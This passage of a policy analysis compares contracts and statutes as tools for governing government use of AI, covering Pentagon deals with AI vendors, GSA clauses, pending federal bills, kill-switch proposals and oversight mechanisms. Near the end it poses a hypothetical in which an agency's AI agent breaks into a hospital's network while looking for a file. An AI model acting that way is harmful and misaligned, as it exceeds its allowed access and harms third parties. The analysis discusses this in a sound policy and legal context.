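The same wording can have quite different effects in a statute and in a contract. The statute that banned Kaspersky's software covered every federal agency and, through a standard clause, every contractor. Anthropic's two bans covered only the customers who had agreed to them, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

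| | Contract term | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The parties who signed, and subcontractors if the term flows down | Everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed |
| Who writes it? | Agency officials and the vendor's lawyers, or GSA for many agencies at once | Legislators, after lobbying by vendors and others |
| Who can read it? | Often only the parties | Anyone, though officials may keep their reading of it secret |
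| Who interprets it first? | Usually the agency that is also the customer | The agency or company that has to obey it, or a regulator if the law sets one up |
| How fast can it change? | In days, if both sides agree | Usually in months or years |
| What follows a breach? | Usually money, or the end of the deal | Fines, court orders or prosecution, if the law provides for them |
| How long does it last? | Until the contract ends or the parties amend it | Until the legislature changes it or it expires |
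| Can people harmed by the system act on it? | Rarely | Only if the law lets them sue |

### What an injured outsider can do

Suppose the Army command that profiled a million Americans used an OpenAI model to do it, in breach of OpenAI's amended agreement. If one of those people sued for breach of contract, she would almost certainly lose, because American courts rarely let outsiders enforce a government contract.

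The Supreme Court's decision in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) shows how strict this rule is. Drug makers had signed contracts with the federal government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran such clinics sued the companies, alleging overcharges. Although the price cap existed to help those clinics, the Court rejected the suit because the contracts only repeated duties from a statute, and Congress had not let the clinics sue under that statute. OpenAI's limits also rely on existing statutes, so a court would probably treat our plaintiff the same way.

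A statute can give people a right to sue over surveillance, but they still have to show that the surveillance affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. A right to sue over secret surveillance is of little use unless somebody also has a duty to notify the people affected.

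A contract can even make it harder for injured people to sue the vendor. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor escapes state-law liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A vendor that loosened a filter at the Pentagon's request, as Google reportedly must, might try this defense if someone harmed by the model sued.

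Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on draft legislation from a House Democrat that would help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers for damages.

### The case for regulating through purchases

The usual argument for contracts is speed. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance limit in about three days. GSA took seven and a half months, including two rounds of public comment, to turn its March draft into a mandatory clause.

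In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill called the FRONTIER Act. This took seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called "fast for Congress on anything". The House then referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. State legislatures can be faster. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, came into force about a year after it was introduced.

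Contracts can also be more specific than statutes. A city can cap the share of honest claimants that its own fraud system may flag, but a legislature can hardly set one figure for every system in the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, partly on the grounds that the technology will change faster than "prescriptive rules can track".

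The argument from buying power is weaker for large AI companies because the typical state contract is small relative to their revenue. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "a core governance tool" and the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. Its analysis of more than 600 state contracts collected by the privacy group EPIC found a median value of about $1 million. At the revenue rate Anthropic announced in February, the company took in that much in under forty minutes. A company that large would probably refuse to change its model for a $1 million contract. A state has much more influence over a small firm that sells benefits software or police analytics and has few customers outside government.

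Purchasing terms may give states a legal advantage. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers. Courts often let a state's purchasing terms stand despite a federal law of this kind, because they treat a state choosing what to buy as a customer rather than a regulator. The Supreme Court did so in 1993 for a labor agreement on the cleanup of Boston Harbor. It had refused in 1986, when Wisconsin would not buy from companies that repeatedly broke labor law, because Wisconsin was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases. Under these cases, a California contract clause on the safety of a chatbot the state is buying would have a good chance of being upheld, but a refusal to buy from any company that has an unsafe model elsewhere would not.

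Supporters of regulating through purchasing hope that terms written for the government will end up protecting everyone. This has happened with other products. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers had little reason to build a separate, less efficient line for other customers, and the standard soon became normal in the industry.

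No AI contract term seems to have spread to commercial products in this way. Zava has advised private companies to copy GSA's side-by-side testing period, and Australian lawyers expected private customers to borrow from their government's clauses, but neither shows that companies have adopted the terms. The term that has clearly spread, "any lawful use", moved from one part of the government to another. Tillipman traced it from Hegseth's memorandum to GSA's first draft, and GSA then narrowed it.

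GSA's clause has been mandatory only since October, so it may be too early to judge. There is also reason to expect less spread to other customers than with computers, because an AI company can give the government a separate version of a model under separate terms. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, which had fewer safeguards than the public version. The duty to report weakened guardrails within seven days is more likely to spread, because a vendor that has built a process for noticing such changes can tell other customers with little extra work.

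Statutes have so far spread more readily than contract terms. New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and AEI counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this type. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### Tillipman's objections and the replies

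Tillipman does not dispute that contracts are quick, but she objects that they lack the "democratic accountability, public deliberation, and institutional durability" of statutes, and that this matters most for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Two officials and a vendor can negotiate away a limit that, if it were in a statute, Congress would have to repeal in public. She thinks the administration's rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation makes things worse because, as it removes standard procedures, more depends on what each vendor negotiates.

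She also doubts that contract language has much effect by itself. Once the government has deployed a model, enforcement depends on the technical controls the vendor still has. The history of Claude Gov supports her view, because Anthropic had a clear promise but no way to check whether it was kept.

Nobody seems to have answered her directly, but several writers defend purchasing as a form of governance. In *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) begin with New Orleans, where the public learned in 2018 that the police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. They conclude that cities should fix how they buy such tools. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes California governments using purchases to get more transparency from AI vendors. The law professor Cary Coglianese agreed in an interview with Federal News Network that contracts can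 secure this kind of transparency for the buying agency.

These writers and Tillipman mostly discuss different bargains. In these writers' examples, the buyer wants a safeguard that the seller would rather not provide. A city that wants an accuracy test can refuse to sign without one, and it has good reason to enforce the term afterwards. In the Pentagon dispute, the seller wanted the safeguard and the buyer did not. The buyer could end the deal, interpret the terms and punish the seller, so the safeguard could last only as long as the buyer tolerated it. Purchasing therefore works as regulation when the government is trying to control the vendor, but works badly when somebody needs to control the government.

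Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks regulating AI by contract works badly. In *AI regulation by contract*, he told a committee of the British Parliament that the UK's approach was "inadequate" because its purchasing guidelines are abstract, its public bodies lack digital skills, and buyers may have conflicts of interest. Elsewhere he argues that vendors have more influence than buyers over the benchmarks in a contract, and then control the self-assessments that show whether they met them.

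A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, uses a welfare department to illustrate the conflict of interest. The purchasing office is supposed to make sure that the department uses AI responsibly, but it works for the department, which wants its fraud detector by spring. A central buyer such as GSA avoids some of this conflict because it doesn't run the programs that use the software. However, it still answers to the same president as the agencies it buys for, and its first draft would have removed safeguards. An article in Lawfare criticized the draft, saying it "reads like too many competing agendas forced into a single instrument".

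Sanchez-Graells's criticism holds for a city with no engineers, but it is less convincing for a buyer like the Pentagon, which runs its own tests. A small agency could rely on test results from GSA or the Commerce Department's AI testing center instead of running its own tests, if either published them.

Vendors influence statutes too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. But Khan could read and criticize the blueprint provision by provision before Congress acted on it. The public saw OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon only after the two sides had made it, and then only in part. The White House's dealings with developers over safety are hardly more open. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported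 in August that the White House and developers were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### Where existing statutes stop

The case for contracts is strongest where legislation does not cover a subject. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and none of them wanted the EU to supervise its military.

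The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a defense ministry buys a system to rank artillery targets, the Act does not cover it. If the police later use the same system to find burglars, the Act applies to that use. A company that also sells the underlying model to ordinary customers must still meet the Act's general duties for such models, including safety testing for the most capable ones. But those duties apply to the company and do not restrict how the ministry uses the system. The limits on that use come from the law of war, the country's own law and whatever terms the contract contains.

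The American state laws have a similar limit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies that develop the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Neither law imposes duties on an agency that uses one of these models.

The state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude most of what Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the risk must involve death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident", so a surveillance program that runs for years and injures nobody doesn't qualify. California's SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exception similar to the contract term "any lawful use".

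A government buyer can still use these laws. An agency could write a developer's published safety framework into the contract, name the version, and require notice if the developer weakens it. Commitments the developer had only made publicly would then become contractual obligations to the agency.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so the act is the most likely place for a statute on military AI. The 2026 act already contained provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

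The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and terminate its operation. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft also forbids leaving a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon to AI. It does not forbid using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban.

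The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A proposed two-thirds budget cut to the office that would test whether the weapons work could undo much of the benefit of that language.

The draft also requires covered systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", so violating the Pentagon's weapons directive would violate the statute. But the Pentagon could still make a forbidden use lawful by changing the directive, unless the statute itself forbids that use.

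If the draft became law, it would narrow the meaning of "lawful" and so tighten every contract with an "any lawful use" clause at once, without Google or xAI having to negotiate anything. The debate over OpenAI's agreement mostly missed this advantage of tying limits to law. Such limits do little while the law is permissive, but they tighten automatically when Congress passes stricter laws.

The draft is weaker on surveillance. The Arms Control Association calls its protections there less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, by Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly (with Representative Suhas Subramanyam). The association's account of the draft mentions no rule on "any lawful use" clauses and no protection for a vendor that refuses one. No other bill on either subject seems to have advanced.

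Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version and the Senate committee had approved the draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, so negotiators from the two chambers could still drop the Senate's weapons rules.

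### Three federal proposals on frontier AI

The other bills that could replace contract terms deal with how developers build and release their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

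| Bill | Status | What the law would decide | What contracts would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revision of the July bill | Outside verification of models; emergency orders | How safe a model must be for a given job; use limits |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff on December 3 | Whether a developer may release a model at all | Whether an approved model suits the task; use limits |
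| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Safety standards, government testing, liability | Use limits, and most safety terms for the first 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most to negotiators because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would affect contracts mainly by changing who can stop a model and how. Under the bill's July version, summarized in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer that received an emergency order could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a month of defiance could cost more than the full value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

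The July version also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that provision had been law in June, the administration could hardly have used export controls for that purpose when it got two Anthropic models switched off. The provision would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, which excluded Claude for other reasons.

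Schiff's MONITOR bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. An agency buying an approved model could drop some of its own basic safety checks, as a hospital does when it buys a licensed drug. It would still have to check how well the model does the agency's own work, such as answering questions about veterans' pensions.

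The SAFE AI outline from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would leave the least to contract negotiators. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center could require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast capabilities grow. Jacobs wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

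The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft would cover people whom no contract protects. If an agency's AI agent broke into a hospital's network while looking for a file, the hospital could sue the developer, because the model had done something unintended to a third party. The woman in the Army's database would probably still have no claim against OpenAI, because the model did exactly what its user asked.

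As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would limit what a government customer does with a model that has passed its tests. The regulator would assess whether the model is safe to release, but not whether the Defense Intelligence Agency may use it to sort location data.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it were signed in January 2027, agencies would depend on their own contract terms until the middle of 2028. All three proposals expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress.

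Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency will "fall short" without binding federal standards, and that independent audits must be mandatory. FRONTIER in its current form would not provide those binding standards.

One smaller bill could conflict with current contracting policy. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. But under President Trump's June memorandum, no company should be able to disable a system the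 military depends on. If the bill applied to models on Pentagon networks, a vendor could not comply with both. Congress could avoid the conflict by giving the duty to whoever operates each copy of a model, which for a classified deployment would often be the Pentagon.

### Statutes that set the terms of contracts

Congress can combine statutes with contract terms by passing a law on what every contract must contain and leaving the details to each contract. It already does this for disputes and for Kaspersky's products, and contracting officers insert the required clauses without negotiating them.

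For AI models in national security work, the law could require a short list of minimum contract terms. Each contract would have to name the model version, require notice when a new version refuses different things, identify who shuts the system down, and give a cleared auditor outside the chain of command access to the logs. The law would have to mention other transaction agreements explicitly, since a rule that covers only ordinary procurement contracts would miss deals like Anthropic's and, apparently, OpenAI's. The Senate's weapons rules would indirectly have some of the same effect, because if the Pentagon must keep records of how a system selected its targets, it has to buy software that produces them.

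A minimum set by statute would also protect vendors from losing contracts to competitors that accept weaker limits, because no vendor could offer to drop a term that the law requires. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business partly because a competitor was willing to sign without the same limits.

The drawback of setting minimum contract terms by statute is that they can become the most an agency will accept. An official who has included the required terms may refuse to discuss others, and lawmakers who cannot agree on surveillance may settle for a vague requirement that every agency already meets. Minimum terms work better for procedures such as notices and logs, which both parties can check, than for phrases like "appropriate human judgment".

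Congress could instead require the Pentagon to publish the use limits in its AI contracts, with classified details removed. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 offers a precedent, since it requires the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. Publishing a use limit would rarely endanger an operation. OpenAI posted some of its terms the day after reaching its agreement, and the Pentagon continued its work. Rival vendors, reporters and members of Congress could compare published terms and ask why one company's ban on surveillance has an exception that another's lacks, though publication would not stop a bad contract.

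A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Pentagon to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Reports to the Pentagon would help its officials more than the public, and vendors could ignore the voluntary guidance.

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells proposes that an outside regulator, rather than purchasing offices, oversee how public bodies adopt digital technology, with mandatory requirements for both the public body and the vendor. This would address the weakness Tillipman identified, because the customer would no longer be the first judge of its own conduct. The proposal would be hard to apply to intelligence work, where the regulator's staff would need clearances from the agencies they were inspecting.

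LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say before the government starts using a large AI system. It compares these systems to senior officials, whom the Senate must confirm. Lower-ranking employees don't need confirmation because each can do only limited damage, but an AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The strength of the check would depend on whether Congress had to vote to block a system or to approve it. Under the arms export law, Congress has to pass a resolution to stop a large sale, usually over a president's veto, and it has never blocked one that way. Requiring a vote in favor would be a much stronger check, but an unrelated dispute could then delay a useful system for months.

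The simplest change would limit retaliation against vendors that refuse a contract term. Congress could restrict Section 4713 to risks created by "an adversary", as Section 3252 already is, or specify that openly refusing a term is not by itself a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from the company, end its contracts and tell prime contractors to use a different model for Pentagon work. But it would have to do so under ordinary purchasing rules, without declaring an American company a danger to national security.
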